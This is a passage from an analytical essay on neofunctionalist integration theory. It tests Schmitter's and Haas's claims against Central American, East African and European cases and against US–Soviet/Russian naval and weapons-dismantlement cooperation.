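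The ministers did not reach agreement. On 31 December 1970 the Honduran congress passed Decree 97, which gave the government sweeping powers over imports. Britain's embassy in Tegucigalpa reported the decision to the FCO as a consequence of the failed talks. Mariscal writes in *Dinámica histórica y crisis de la integración centroamericana* that a disappointed Honduras withdrew from the General Treaty through this decree. From then on it made separate trade agreements with individual neighbours. The other four countries carried on, and trade within the region passed $1 billion by 1980 before debt and civil wars cut it by more than half.

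| Period | What happened | Best label | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958–1960 | The governments replace partial free trade with the General Treaty and a permanent secretariat. | Spillover | The push came mainly from outside the region. |
| 1961–1968 | They create specialised bodies for payments, transport and communications. | Spill-around | They gave up the joint allocation of factories. |
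| 1968 | They agree on an emergency tax. | Encapsulation | A common tax is arguably a new subject. |
| 1969–1970 | Honduras fights El Salvador and later ends free trade. | Spillback, for Honduras | It stayed in the regional bank. |
| 1971–1980 | The other four keep trading freely and attempt little else. | Encapsulation | The war had stopped trade between two of the founders. |

The label in the last row depends on which members one looks at. The market ran for a decade among the four despite a bitter quarrel nearby, but it stopped working between El Salvador and Honduras as soon as they fought. Wider politics therefore affected the arrangement only where the quarrelling countries were also the trading partners, which is the case that matters most for judging whether cooperation can survive hostility.

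### What the model missed

Honduras fits Schmitter's profile of a defector reasonably well. It was poorer than most of its partners and had a strong grievance about its share. Nicaragua also ran deficits with the region but stayed in. Its sales to the region rose from $2.8 million in 1960 to $46 million in 1970, while those of Honduras rose from $8.1 million to only $18 million. The equity rule seems to explain why Honduras left and Nicaragua, which gained more, stayed.

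The Honduran figure for 1970 dates from after the war, when Honduras had lost its Salvadoran customers. The British embassy noted that the country's balance with the rest of Central America had deteriorated particularly that year. The war therefore worsened the inequity that Honduras gave as its reason for leaving. Honduras might have left anyway, but we cannot tell from these numbers.

Schmitter anticipated the objection. He had excluded from his theory any case in which one member uses force to make another comply with joint decisions. In a note to his 1970 article, he adds that violence not directly related to integration does not disprove the theory and may not even make it irrelevant, and he refers to the war between El Salvador and Honduras. His defence is fair up to a point, because El Salvador did not invade to enforce a joint decision such as a tariff.

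But this defence makes the theory too hard to test. If the war had nothing to do with the common market, it was an outside shock that the theory need not explain. If resentment over trade and Salvadoran investment helped cause it, integration contributed to organised violence between members, which is outside the theory's scope. Either way, the most important event in the common market's first decade does not count against the theory. A forecaster in 1968 using Schmitter's variables would have looked at trade balances, interest groups and officials, and would have had no reason to look at who was farming which land.

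The prediction that one defection halts the whole process also needs qualifying. Honduras's departure ended serious attempts at joint industrial planning, which were already going badly, but trade among the remaining members kept growing. The prediction is right if "halt" means that the members stopped extending their cooperation. The hypothesis about good results that come too fast is harder to assess. Trade ran about two years ahead of the planners' expectations, and a backlash followed, but Hondurans complained about how the gains were distributed. Slower growth with the same distribution might have annoyed them just as much.

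Axline makes a more basic criticism in *Latin American Regional Integration*, that neofunctionalism failed to explain Latin America even after neofunctionalists had added spill-around and encapsulation to the possible outcomes. The step-by-step logic depends on early decisions being uncontroversial and bringing visible rewards, as they did among industrial economies that wanted to trade more. In poor countries the goal was industry, and nobody could treat the location of a tyre factory as a technical detail. Axline also points out that the members of the Latin American schemes were not aiming at political union, so the theory measured progress towards a goal they had not set.

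Schmitter could accept most of this. He concluded from Central America that initial mistrust and unfavourable conditions would keep such schemes from gaining enough momentum to expand, and in 2002 he expected the same of newer ones in Africa. Axline's point still weakens his account because it changes the explanation for stagnation. If every economic question is political from the start, a scheme does not stagnate because its technical work has failed to become political. It may stagnate because it never had any technical work that could be done without political interference.

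### East Africa

The East African Community collapsed after Schmitter's 1970 article appeared, so it tests his theory on an outcome he did not know. Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania had inherited a common market from British rule, along with joint services that included railways, harbours, a postal system and an airline. In 1967 they signed a treaty to reorganise these arrangements. Kenya had most of the industry, so the treaty allowed Uganda and Tanzania to tax some Kenyan manufactures and created a development bank that would lend mostly to those two countries.

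The compensation did not satisfy Tanzania and Uganda, and Kenya came to feel that it was paying for its partners. In 1971 Idi Amin seized power in Uganda. Tanzania's president, Julius Nyerere, refused to sit with him, so the council of three presidents, which had to settle the major questions, did not meet again. The airline broke up in early 1977, Tanzania closed its border with Kenya, and by mid-year the partners could not agree on a budget. The Community stopped functioning, and its members divided the railways and aircraft among themselves. Only a few of its institutions survived, including the development bank.

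This is much fuller spillback than in Central America, where four members kept free trade and the specialised bodies continued. It broadly supports the equity rule, since the distribution of gains was the standing grievance and partial compensation preceded the spillback. It also fits Schmitter's remark that great inequality combined with few cross-border groups is dangerous. However, neither Amin's coup nor Nyerere's refusal to meet him had anything to do with the Community's performance. As with the 1969 war in Central America, a quarrel from outside the Community stopped the governing body from working when the members most needed it for bargaining.

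The case fits badly with the claim that spillback is most likely early. Some of the common services were half a century old, and the three governments were giving up assets that would be very expensive to replace. Schmitter could reply that the colonial decades don't count, because the theory concerns voluntary cooperation and the three states became independent only in the early 1960s. That is reasonable, but the railways existed regardless of who had built them, and the cost of splitting them did not deter the three governments.

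An earlier critic, Abdul Aziz Jalloh, had concluded from African cases that the list of variables Schmitter drew up with Haas was irrelevant and incomplete. Schmitter replied that he was not convinced Africa needed different variables, though he could imagine weighting the same ones differently depending on how developed a region was. The East African collapse tends to support Jalloh, because personal hostility between two heads of state is not on the list and changing the weights would not add it.

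### Disintegration in the European Union

During the euro crisis, Schmitter returned to the theory with the political scientist Zoe Lefkofridi to see what it implied about the possible break-up of the European Union. They listed the conditions under which neofunctionalists had expected integration to succeed, such as fairly even benefits, convergence between richer and poorer members, respect for common rules and growing public support. They then checked whether each condition still held, and treated each failure as a reason to think disintegration more likely.

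The results were mixed. The members had become more interdependent, common law had expanded step by step, and experts had been as influential as the theory predicted. But Germany had gained far more from trade than its partners, and the members' economies were moving apart. In 2014 and 2015 unemployment was 4.7 per cent in Germany and 22.5 per cent in Greece. Public attention to Europe had grown, also as predicted, but the parties that gained from it were mostly hostile to integration.

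Lefkofridi and Schmitter used spillback more loosely than Schmitter had in 1970. They used it to mean that members no longer wanted to handle some policy jointly, so a single country's exit from the euro would qualify. When Germany proposed in July 2015 that Greece take a "time out" from the currency, they saw the proposal as an unprecedented spillback designed for one member.

Greece stayed, while Britain, which had never joined the euro, voted in 2016 to leave the Union and left in 2020. By the equity rule alone, Greece should have been the likelier to leave, since the Greeks had much more reason to complain about their economic return. Schmitter's other conditions fit the outcome better. Leaving the euro would have been ruinously expensive for Greece, while Britain had stayed out of several common policies and more of its citizens thought of themselves as exclusively national than in any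 other of the fifteen older members. The cost of exit and the strength of other ties seem to affect what a dissatisfied member does at least as much as how dissatisfied it is.

Lefkofridi and Schmitter's method has a logical difficulty, which they partly acknowledge. If gains are uneven where the theory predicted even ones, a critic can say that the theory is wrong about integration, while they can say that it is right and the Union is in danger. We could tell which reading is correct only from later events, and only if somebody had said beforehand how many failed conditions the Union could survive.

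### What would count against the theory?

Schmitter did name findings that would count against his model. One is that trade between members rises sharply while their sense of inequality and their cross-border interest groups stay the same. Another is that governments give a common institution more authority although none of the model's conditions has changed. A third is that one of the four contradictions appears and governments neither compensate the losers nor look for alternatives.

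Central America passes the last of these tests, since the ministers met repeatedly in 1970 to look for a remedy. This test is easy to pass, because almost any government whose market is collapsing will hold meetings about it. A harder test would be whether the theory can predict which remedy they would choose, and on that it is vague. Schmitter admits that the model predicts the beginnings of integration and its first few cycles very poorly, because accidents and personalities matter most at that stage. He expects its predictions to improve with each successful cycle, but grants that it might never predict much about schemes that encapsulate early, which he considers the most common kind. His evidence that they are common is informal, with no count of how many arrangements encapsulated, expanded or collapsed.

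The number of variables makes matters worse. For the priming cycles, Schmitter lists five kinds of change within and between the member states, such as shifts in their relative power, and five regional processes, such as perceived equity. Even if each could only be high or low, there would be 1,024 combinations. He had perhaps five European cycles to set against these, all from the same organisation, and a few from Latin America. With so few cases, one can nearly always find a combination that fits what happened.

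Schmitter knew this, and said that many of his hypotheses about single pairs of variables would probably turn out to be false if anyone could isolate them. Nobody could, he said, because there were too few cases and everything in them changed at once. His remedy was to study the variables in combination from the start. That may well describe integration more accurately, but it requires more cases than studying the variables in pairs.

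Leon Lindberg and Stuart Scheingold, who studied the European Community, had suggested treating each decision as a separate case, which would turn one organisation into hundreds of observations. Schmitter doubted that this would help much, because decisions in the same organisation are not independent. The same governments make them under the same rules, and a deal on farm prices in one year affects the deal on tariffs in the next. He was right, but his objection applies equally to his own decision cycles, because each starts from the outcome of the one before.

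## Why did Haas call integration theory obsolescent, and did he take it back?

Schmitter responded to the theory's failures by adding outcomes and variables. In the mid-1970s Haas, his teacher, announced that theories of regional integration, including his own, were becoming obsolescent. He thought European governments had changed how they made decisions, so a theory that had once described them well now described them less and less. Near the end of his life he withdrew this verdict, but he then defended a theory with much more limited claims than the one he had published in 1958.

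### The empty chair

In 1965 the European Commission tried the kind of package deal that Haas had expected from a common institution. France wanted lasting funding for the common agricultural policy. The Commission offered it, but tied it to an independent income for the Community and more budgetary power for its parliament. The French president, Charles de Gaulle, opposed both. The talks failed at the end of June, and French ministers boycotted the Council, where the six governments took their joint decisions, for about seven months. This became known as the empty chair crisis.

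De Gaulle also objected to majority voting, which under the treaty would cover more subjects from January 1966. France came back after the six met in Luxembourg that month and agreed to seek unanimity whenever a member's very important interests were at stake. They did not agree on what would happen if they failed to reach it, but in practice each government kept something close to a veto.

Schmitter's labels are hard to apply to this outcome because the choice of label depends on the baseline. The Community kept all its subjects, so scope stayed constant. Level hardly changed from how the governments had been deciding until then, which would make the outcome encapsulation. But level fell relative to what the treaty had promised for 1966, and Schmitter has no name for a fall in level at constant scope.

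Ruggie and colleagues simply attribute Haas's loss of faith in his theory to de Gaulle. They were friends who knew him well and may be right about what shook his confidence, but his published argument does not depend on de Gaulle. In *Turbulent fields and the theory of regional integration* (1976), Haas dated the new behaviour of governments from 1968, two years after the boycott had ended. In a note he treated the boycott as hard bargaining. De Gaulle had threatened to block what the others wanted until he got a concession, and he dropped the threat after long negotiations in which his partners offered side-payments and he reduced his demands. Haas thought Britain had done much the same in 1975, when it sought lower contributions to the Community's budget.

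### From repair to obsolescence

At first Haas tried to revise the theory. Rosamond (2005), in *The uniting of Europe and the foundation of EU studies*, traces these revisions, starting with Haas's preface to the 1968 second edition of his book. Haas regretted having set national feeling aside. He noted that there had been nobody like de Gaulle when the coal and steel arrangement began, and he began to consider influences from outside the region.

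In *The Study of Regional Integration*, Haas (1970) dropped his old definition of integration as a shift of loyalties because he accepted Joseph Nye's criticism of it. He complained that scholars added "fudge variables" whenever the usual ones failed to explain a case, and he listed Hoffmann's "high politics" among the "mythical animals" they should stop talking about. He also credited Schmitter's idea of encapsulation with exposing the common mistake of treating an organisation's success as progress towards integration.

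Rosamond points to a deeper problem that Haas raised in the same essay. Haas had explained spillover by the behaviour of people who pursued short-term interests and muddled through without any grand design. But he also predicted that successful spillover would eventually make cooperation a matter of open political dispute, so his explanation would apply less as that prediction came true.

In his 1975 monograph *The Obsolescence of Regional Integration Theory*, Haas stopped trying to repair the theory and advised scholars to devise new theories for new problems. Sandholtz and Stone Sweet point out in *Neo-functionalism and Supranational Governance* that his evidence was less bleak than his title. He found that the Community could act on more subjects than at its founding and that its overall level of integration had stayed the same, with gains in some respects and losses in others.

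In Schmitter's terms this is spill-around, and it happened in the one region where the theory was supposed to work. Some people in Brussels were content with that. In 1973 Ralf Dahrendorf, a German sociologist who served on the Commission, asked whether a wider range of activities had to bring the central power that the Commission was demanding. Haas's measurements were rough, however. To compare years in *Turbulent fields*, he used Leon Lindberg's ratings for the earlier years and rated 1975 himself, so some of the change may only reflect the different raters.

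### Why "obsolescent" and not "false"

Haas called integration theory obsolescent because, he claimed, most governments had behaved as his assumptions required and had later stopped doing so. A false theory would have been wrong about the cases it set out to explain. He also thought the change was incomplete, and Hussain (2011), in *Turbulence á la Haas, Disjointed Incrementalism á la N.A.F.T.A*, quotes his remark that propositions "do not disappear overnight" and go out of use gradually. But he was not entirely consistent. On the first page of the monograph he called the familiar theories "obsolete in Western Europe".

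Haas was rather generous to the theory in calling it obsolescent. The word implies that the theory had been right about the Community's early years, which Alter and Steinberg's evidence on steel gives good reason to doubt. It also makes the theory harder to refute, because one can say that its time had passed if integration stalls after 1968, and that its time has returned if integration picks up again. To avoid this, Haas needed to specify in advance when the theory applies, and he partly did so by naming three assumptions that governments no longer met.

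### Three assumptions that no longer held

Integration theorists had assumed that integration would end in a definable set of institutions, perhaps a federal government. By the mid-1970s Haas saw mostly committees, and he doubted that any "final" set of regional institutions would emerge. In February 1974, for example, the Council set up an Economic Policy Committee to replace two older ones, and the new committee apparently still had to compete with a third.

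Theorists had also assumed that a government with conflicting ties would put its regional partners before outsiders. But Community members were now making complex trade agreements with East European countries, Brazil and some Middle Eastern states, and the Community's procedure for negotiating such agreements jointly was breaking down. Some of these agreements were purely bilateral, while others involved the Community only in the arrangements for consultation.

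The remaining assumption was that governments decide by what Haas called disjointed incrementalism, settling one limited question at a time without working out how the answers will fit together. Their interests are partly shared and partly opposed, and none of them is sure what a decision will lead to. Spillover depends heavily on this way of deciding. A government that agrees to joint rules on steel, and only later finds that it needs joint rules on railways, can end up in a union it never chose. It is much harder to draw a government into such a union if it considers the railways before it signs.

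### Turbulence and fragmented issue linkage

Haas thought governments had begun to ask such questions because their surroundings had become turbulent. He took the word from the organisational researchers Emery and Trist, who used it in 1965 to describe surroundings so interconnected that an organisation cannot foresee the results of its own actions. In Haas's account, governments had become aware of new connections between countries, between policy areas and between their own aims. A customs union works through a simple incentive, since firms trade more when tariffs fall. Inflation, energy supply and industrial research respond much less to that incentive, and a measure that helps with one may make another worse.

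Haas deliberately avoided formally defining turbulence, which leaves the concept open to his own complaint about fudge variables. Ruggie and colleagues use the word differently, for the growth of public controversy as voters and parties notice who wins and loses from integration. That is closer to what Schmitter called politicisation. In the 1976 article, Haas was more concerned with decision-makers' uncertainty.

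A government that no longer trusts single steps could try to analyse the whole problem and find the best solution for everyone. Haas called this the rational-analytic style. It requires reliable knowledge of causes and effects and agreement on which aims matter most, and European governments had neither. Haas observed something between single steps and full analysis, fragmented issue linkage, in which governments tied some issues together and left others out, in shifting combinations. He thought this began only in a crisis, by which he meant gradually growing doubt about causes, priorities and the future. Schmitter's decision cycles also begin with a crisis, but a crisis in Haas's sense has no clear starting date, so it would be hard to say when a cycle began.

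Research policy was one of Haas's cases. Governments had gradually dismantled the research projects of Euratom, the atomic energy community, and joint work on space and aircraft had fared similarly. In January 1974 they adopted Dahrendorf's plan for coordinating research, and a new committee, CREST, began work that spring. Its members were civil servants who made research policy at home, whereas those on the previous committee had been too junior to commit their governments. They were to decide what research the Community should pay for, assess the national programmes together and adjust them where needed. Under the step-by-step method, the Commission would have proposed one project and hoped for another later, but now each joint project had to fit in with each government's own research.

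An understanding between France and Germany shows the links to outsiders more clearly. The two governments agreed on common aims, tactics and an order of action against recession and inflation, but they also planned to coordinate these measures with changes in American economic policy and with negotiations with developing countries. Their regional plan therefore depended partly on decisions in Washington.

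Haas thought officials were improvising this way of making decisions, because they had lost faith in the established methods before rethinking their aims. He therefore had little reason to assume that it would last, and Sandholtz and Stone Sweet conclude that he misjudged what would follow. He expected policy-making in the Community to become more fragmented, and global problems to weaken the push for regional solutions. But the Community later developed extensive authority over research and the environment, two of the subjects that had looked so difficult in 1975, and competition from outside Europe seems to have encouraged further integration. Sandholtz and Stone Sweet also report that trade between members, European legislation, litigation and lobbying all grew steadily through the 1960s and 1970s. These figures count against the idea that integration had stopped, but they do not show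 whether governments were settling issues one by one or in packages.

### What happens to a technical task inside a package

Haas had once thought that package deals held the Community together. In 1970 he argued that they had prevented bitter quarrels in Europe over the gains from integration by letting miners, railways and farmers keep special benefits that a free market would have ended. He was replying to Roger Hansen, who believed that Europe had avoided such quarrels because the market spread the gains fairly evenly. The earlier deals were among regional partners, and each was supposed to strengthen the common institutions. The packages of the mid-1970s could include outsiders, and governments could put them together differently the next time. Linking subjects had helped cooperation to expand, but it could now also make cooperation depend on unrelated quarrels.

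Suppose the invented river commission's flood warnings are worth 5 a year to the downstream state, while the upstream state, which has to maintain the gauges, loses 1. The upstream state will take part only if it gets something in return, such as cheap electricity worth 3. If a new government downstream ends the electricity deal that made the cooperation possible, the upstream state has no reason to keep the gauges running, however accurate the warnings have been.

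A task can be at risk even if both sides gain from it. If the warnings are worth 5 to the downstream country and 1 to the upstream country, the upstream government can suspend them and lose 1 while its neighbour loses 5. That may be tempting during a border dispute. A technical task is probably safest when both sides would lose about equally if it stopped, or when it is so obscure that no politician thinks of using it against the other side.

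These cases follow from Haas's account, though he did not work them out himself. They bear on Schmitter's expectation that cooperation will usually become encapsulated, because a task stays encapsulated only if governments keep it out of their packages, and that will become harder as they notice more connections between subjects.

However, a government that uses cooperation as a bargaining chip usually wants something in return for resuming it. France left the Council in 1965 with demands and came back when its partners had met some of them. So a government that suspends a technical arrangement over an unrelated quarrel has not necessarily begun a spillback. To tell, one would have to see whether it sets conditions for its return and whether it comes back once they are met.

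### How many declarations, and was there a retraction?

Haas certainly declared integration theory obsolescent in a 1975 monograph and repeated the argument in 1976. In July 2002, Schmitter counted two declarations, citing the monograph and a page of a 2001 chapter, "Does Constructivism Subsume Neo-functionalism?". Ruggie, Schmitter and their colleagues also counted two, but dated them to 1971 and 1975, so only the monograph is on both lists.

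The other two candidates are unconvincing. The 1971 text is the book version of the 1970 essay, in which Haas defended package deals and asked for better-behaved variables. This suggests he meant to keep the theory. Schmitter cited a page of the 2001 chapter but did not quote it. The chapter's notes begin on that page, and those Rosamond quotes read more like a defence of the theory. Even if Haas called the theory obsolescent again in that chapter, he claimed a success for it in one note, saying he had correctly predicted that integration would not readily occur in Latin America. In another, he said that the core assumptions of a prominent rival, Andrew Moravcsik, were identical with his own.

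Haas took back the claim in his introduction to the 2004 edition of *The Uniting of Europe*. He finished the introduction only weeks before he died, and in it he wrote that neofunctionalism "is no longer obsolescent" (quoted in Rosamond). Schmitter made his count before this edition appeared, so the count does not contradict the reports that Haas changed his mind.

Haas reinstated a fairly modest version of the theory. He now described it as a soft version of rational choice, in which people pursue interests shaped by their values and rethink both if they fail. He looked for common ground with constructivism, which holds that states' interests and identities develop through their dealings with each other. Ruggie and colleagues say he wanted to find out how the theory should be updated. In the 2001 chapter he still limited the theory to industrialised democracies with strong interest groups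 and parties, so his retraction does not extend spillover to other states.

European events had given Haas good reason to reconsider. In 1986 the members signed the Single European Act, a treaty to complete their common market, and they later adopted a common currency. Ruggie and colleagues took up another scholar's remark that Haas had been "wrong about being wrong", but even they thought that spillover might have ended, because the Union was already involved in almost every subject and the public had begun to pay attention. Schmitter was a little more hopeful in an article on Haas's legacy, concluding that a revised version of the theory might still be the best place to start.

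### Moravcsik against Rosamond

In *The European Constitutional Compromise and the neofunctionalist legacy*, Moravcsik (2005) complains that scholars revive neofunctionalism whenever integration advances and abandon it whenever integration stalls, which does not test the theory. He traces the problem to how Haas built the theory, which he sees as a framework of separate claims, for instance that economic interests drive integration, that officials of the common institution shape the bargains, and that earlier decisions have unintended consequences. None of these claims implies the others, so evidence for one does not support the rest. When integration failed to advance steadily, neofunctionalists added new outcomes, including spillback and encapsulation, and blamed obstacles such as nationalism. They still assumed that spillover was the main force behind integration, which they needed to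 show.

Moravcsik then tests the claims one at a time. He accepts that economic interests matter most, but finds that they usually changed for reasons outside the Community. After the war, industrial countries began trading far more manufactured goods with each other, and most of this shift was complete well before the Community finished removing its tariffs. Officials of the common institutions rarely made a decisive difference. Monnet opposed the customs union so strongly in 1955 and 1956 that he repeatedly begged other leaders to abandon it. The consequences were not always unintended either, since governments knew that the common agricultural policy would produce surpluses and adopted it anyway.

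Rosamond defends Haas mainly by arguing that critics have misread him. The word "spillover" is not even in the index of the 1958 book. Rosamond takes it to name something Haas discovered in Europe, while the theory itself is about the conditions under which such a thing can happen. On this reading, the lack of spillover elsewhere supports the theory. Rosamond also stresses how readily Haas and his colleagues criticised themselves, and thinks that people who treat the 1975 monograph as an obituary for the theory have misunderstood it. In that monograph, Haas blamed the disappointment on a failure to allow for changes in people's motives, but Rosamond thinks a concern with such changes had probably been part of the theory all along.

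Rosamond is persuasive about Haas but less so about the theory. Haas was more careful than his reputation suggests, although Moravcsik quotes an early passage in which Haas called the progression from common market to political union "automatic". But revising a theory honestly does not make it true, and can leave it ruling out very little. The Latin American prediction is also weaker than it sounds, because Haas set out the conditions behind it in his 1968 preface, when the region's difficulties were already visible.

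Haas thought Moravcsik's assumptions were the same as his own, so Rosamond doubts that there was ever much of a debate between them. Moravcsik instead takes the claimed resemblance as a sign of how vague neofunctionalism had become. Both theories assume that people pursue their interests fairly rationally. They differ over whether earlier cooperation or outside change creates the demand for more cooperation, and evidence can at least bear on that question.

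Moravcsik's own forecast has not been entirely accurate. In 2005 he thought the division of powers between the Union and its members had reached a stable balance. Nine years later the European Central Bank took over the supervision of the euro area's largest banks, because sharing a currency without sharing supervision had proved dangerous. This looks much like functional spillover, although a financial crisis that began in the United States exposed the problem.

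Even Moravcsik agrees that research on the European Court of Justice has consistently borne out the claims of Haas's neofunctionalism. In the 1960s the Court ruled that European law gives individuals rights which national courts must protect, and that it overrides national law. Sandholtz and Stone Sweet point out that governments had openly opposed these rulings, but could not block the cases and could reverse the results only by unanimously changing the treaty. Moravcsik warns against generalising from the Court to the rest of the Union. His warning seems right, because few international bodies can bind governments against their will. Where there is no such body, cooperation can expand only as far as each government still wants it to.

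## What has narrow technical cooperation between rival powers become?

Rival powers rarely have a court or commission that can bind them, and they cannot rule out a war with each other. Schmitter's theory, however, begins with governments that set up a permanent common institution, and it leaves out cases in which one member uses force against another. His seven labels can still describe cooperation between rivals, because the range of subjects that two governments handle together can grow or shrink with or without an institution, but his predictions apply less well.

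Under the equity rule, a member that gains somewhat less than its partners usually asks for more cooperation. Schmitter thought that members of the European Union worried less than other states about who gained more because they trusted one another not to threaten force. Rivals lack that trust, so if a joint project is worth 7 to one and 10 to the other, the one that gets 7 may fear what its rival will do with the extra 3 and prefer no project.

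Schmitter allowed for "bluff, bombast and brinkmanship". He also thought that integration needed a subject that governments could separate from other issues and manage jointly, with room for compromise. Rivals can sometimes find one, as when two navies that both want fewer collisions agree on how their ships should behave without settling anything else. But Schmitter saw very little room for peaceful compromise over security, which is where cooperation between rival militaries starts, and he expected most organisations to become encapsulated long before they reached it.

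### Five steps instead of authority

Without a joint institution, level in Schmitter's sense would always be zero, so it could not distinguish between agreements made by rivals. A workable substitute is how far a commitment binds each government, which the scale below divides into five steps. The scale adapts Schmitter's concept to the cases that follow and is not his own. The invented examples concern two rival states that test missiles near each other.

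| Step | What each government undertakes | Example (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Talk | To meet and discuss a subject | Officers meet once a year to discuss missile tests. |
| 2. Notify | To tell the other side about specified events | Each state announces a test three days ahead. |
| 3. Exchange data | To hand over specified information regularly | Each hands over flight data after a test. |
| 4. Admit inspection | To let the other side check on the spot | Each lets observers onto its test range. |
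| 5. Accept binding joint decisions | To comply with decisions it cannot make alone | Each cancels a test if a joint panel forbids it. |

This substitution leaves out the officials who, in the original theory, caused growth by using an institution's authority to gain more of it. Moving from notification to data exchange creates no such officials, so the scale gives no reason to expect one step to lead to the next. Governments may also take the steps out of order, and one side may be on a higher step than the other. The scale also omits rules of conduct, such as a promise not to aim missiles at the other state's cities, which may restrain a government more than a duty to announce tests.

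People who write about cooperation between rivals often cite the four cases below. The cases illustrate how the outcomes come about, but we can't use them to estimate how frequent each outcome is, because nobody sampled them from all such agreements, and agreements that run quietly for decades attract few historians. Each case is coded as a single arrangement with its direct successors, excluding any other cooperation between the two governments.

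### Incidents at sea

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships and aircraft followed each other at close range, made threatening manoeuvres and sometimes bumped into one another. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The American navy secretary John Warner and the Soviet admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement at a summit in Moscow in May 1972.

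The agreement sets rules for how commanders behave near each other, but does not limit the size or weapons of either fleet. Commanders may not simulate attacks on the other side's ships, launch objects towards them or shine lights on their bridges, and a ship that watches another must keep a safe distance. The negotiators left out fixed distances, as the U.S. Naval Institute notes, so what counts as safe is a matter of judgement. Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft, reports incidents through naval attachés, and sends a delegation to an annual review. This puts the agreement at the second step, although its rules of conduct probably did more to prevent collisions than the notices did.

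The agreement's scope has hardly changed. The first review, in 1973, produced a protocol that extended the ban on mock attacks to merchant ships, a change small enough to fall within Schmitter's zone of indifference. Winkler (2016), in *Trust Began with a Lie*, quotes the orders the head of the American delegation gave beforehand. His officers were not to posture or show interest in any kind of secret, and were to admit to themselves that the Russians might be right.

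How the agreement fared when relations were bad helps show whether it is also insulated from wider politics. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, describes a close call in 1980, after the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan the previous December. In April an American landing ship, the *Harlan County*, went to watch Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea, and the US Navy counted six violations in eight days. Two more incidents followed. The annual review was due in Moscow on 12 May, and the navy's chief considered postponing it. Pentagon officials had already thought of moving it to Vienna.

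A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, argued against postponing the review. He said the Soviets might call a postponement a breach and demand a new negotiation, and that the review was the place to complain about violations. The Americans went to Moscow but refused the usual lavish outings. The Soviet officers, rather hurt, kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The quarrel affected the hospitality but not the work. Distrust also helped save the meeting, since Cifrino's first argument was that the Soviets might exploit a postponement.

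The agreement faced a harder test in September 1983, when Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, KAL 007. Soviet ships then harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage, and the United States protested through the agreement's procedure. The harassment stopped, according to the American admiral commanding in the Pacific. The Soviets were conciliatory at the next review.

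This evidence comes mostly from American officers, who had reason to think well of their own agreement, but the number of incidents also fell substantially in the first decade. Détente, the thaw in relations during the 1970s, could explain that fall by itself, but in 1985, long after the thaw had ended, Navy Secretary John Lehman still put the frequency of incidents far below that of the 1960s. Dangerous encounters continued. Bogart's *Incidents at Sea*, a review of Winkler's book of the same name, puts the number of reportable incidents with the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies since 1972 at more than 300. In February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately rammed two American ones in the Black Sea. The American ships were there to challenge Soviet claims over those waters, and the agreement covers only waters outside the territorial sea.

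Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, give three reasons for the Soviet decision to sign: fear that an incident would escalate, détente, and the growing similarity of the two navies' surveillance. The agreement outlasted détente, which leaves the other two as possible reasons it lasted. Because the navies watched each other, both stood to lose if the rules lapsed. Captain Edward Melanson, an American delegate, thought the Soviet Navy also valued the agreement because dealing directly with the US Navy set it apart from the other Soviet services. Schmitter expected the officials of a settled arrangement to form this kind of attachment to it.

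Russia inherited the agreement. The U.S. Navy reported a review in Moscow in July 2018, four years after Russia seized Crimea. There was no review in 2020, but the Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) records one in May 2021, nine months before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The invasion is a more severe test of the agreement than any of the earlier crises. Winkler wrote in 2022 that the war might justify withdrawing from the agreement, but that its negotiators had designed it for exactly such times.

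### Paying to dismantle a rival's weapons

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the United States feared that nuclear weapons and materials there would be stolen or sold. Two senators, Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, sponsored Cooperative Threat Reduction, a programme through which the United States paid to secure and destroy them. A 1992 umbrella agreement with Russia provided the legal basis. The programme came to cover nuclear warheads, stores of nuclear material, chemical weapons and jobs for weapons experts. By 2012 it had cost billions of dollars and had deactivated more than 7,600 warheads, according to Physics Today's *Russia ends partnership with the US in weapons reduction pact* (2012).

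The programme reached the fourth step, but only on one side. Russia let American employees and contractors into some of its most sensitive sites, while the United States opened nothing comparable in return. Scope clearly grew and access probably deepened, so on the plane this looks like spillover. It is doubtful that it was spillover in Haas's sense, because the Soviet collapse created the problem and American money made the work possible, whatever the two sides learned from the early projects.

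Neither government was fully committed to the programme. Dvorkin (2015) recalls that Republicans wanted to curtail it during George W. Bush's first term because Russia was spending heavily on modernising its nuclear forces. Russia complained about who would be liable if an American contractor caused an accident. That dispute almost prevented the programme's renewal in 2006, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nunn-Lugar Program Scaled Back*.

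In October 2012 the Russian foreign ministry announced that it would not extend the programme in its existing form. The ministry wanted "a different and more modern legal framework", according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow Threatens to End US-Backed Disarmament Program*. American officials wanted to carry on. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2012) found it unclear what Russia wanted instead.

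The umbrella agreement expired in June 2013. A protocol to an existing multilateral agreement replaced it, and the White House (2013) presented this as a continuation of a long partnership. But American help with destroying chemical weapons ended while Russia still had thousands of tons of chemical agent, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Work with the Russian defence ministry stopped too. The new terms gave Russia more protection on liability by letting it begin legal proceedings if 90 days of talks about a claim failed.

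The remaining work was mainly the protection of nuclear material. In December 2014, Russian officials told their American counterparts in Moscow that Rosatom, the state atomic energy firm, would accept no more help with security at its sites. Roll Call's *Russia Ends U.S. Nuclear Security Treaty, Blames Politics* (2015) describes this work as the last active part of the programme in Russia.

The overall change from 2012 to 2014 is spillback. The 2013 retreat alone is one of the combinations Schmitter did not name, because the two governments dropped some subjects of cooperation but kept American access to sites for the work that continued.

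Russia refused to renew the programme in 2012, seventeen months before it annexed Crimea, although the conflict over Ukraine seems to have brought the final break forward. Its main objection in 2012 was apparently that the United States paid for the programme and ran it. That inequality had been there from the start, but in 1992 Russia needed the money and could tolerate receiving help and admitting inspectors. Twenty years later it needed the money much less, yet it was still being treated as a country that needed help. Wider relations also mattered in 2012, because Moscow was turning its attention to American plans for missile defence in Europe.

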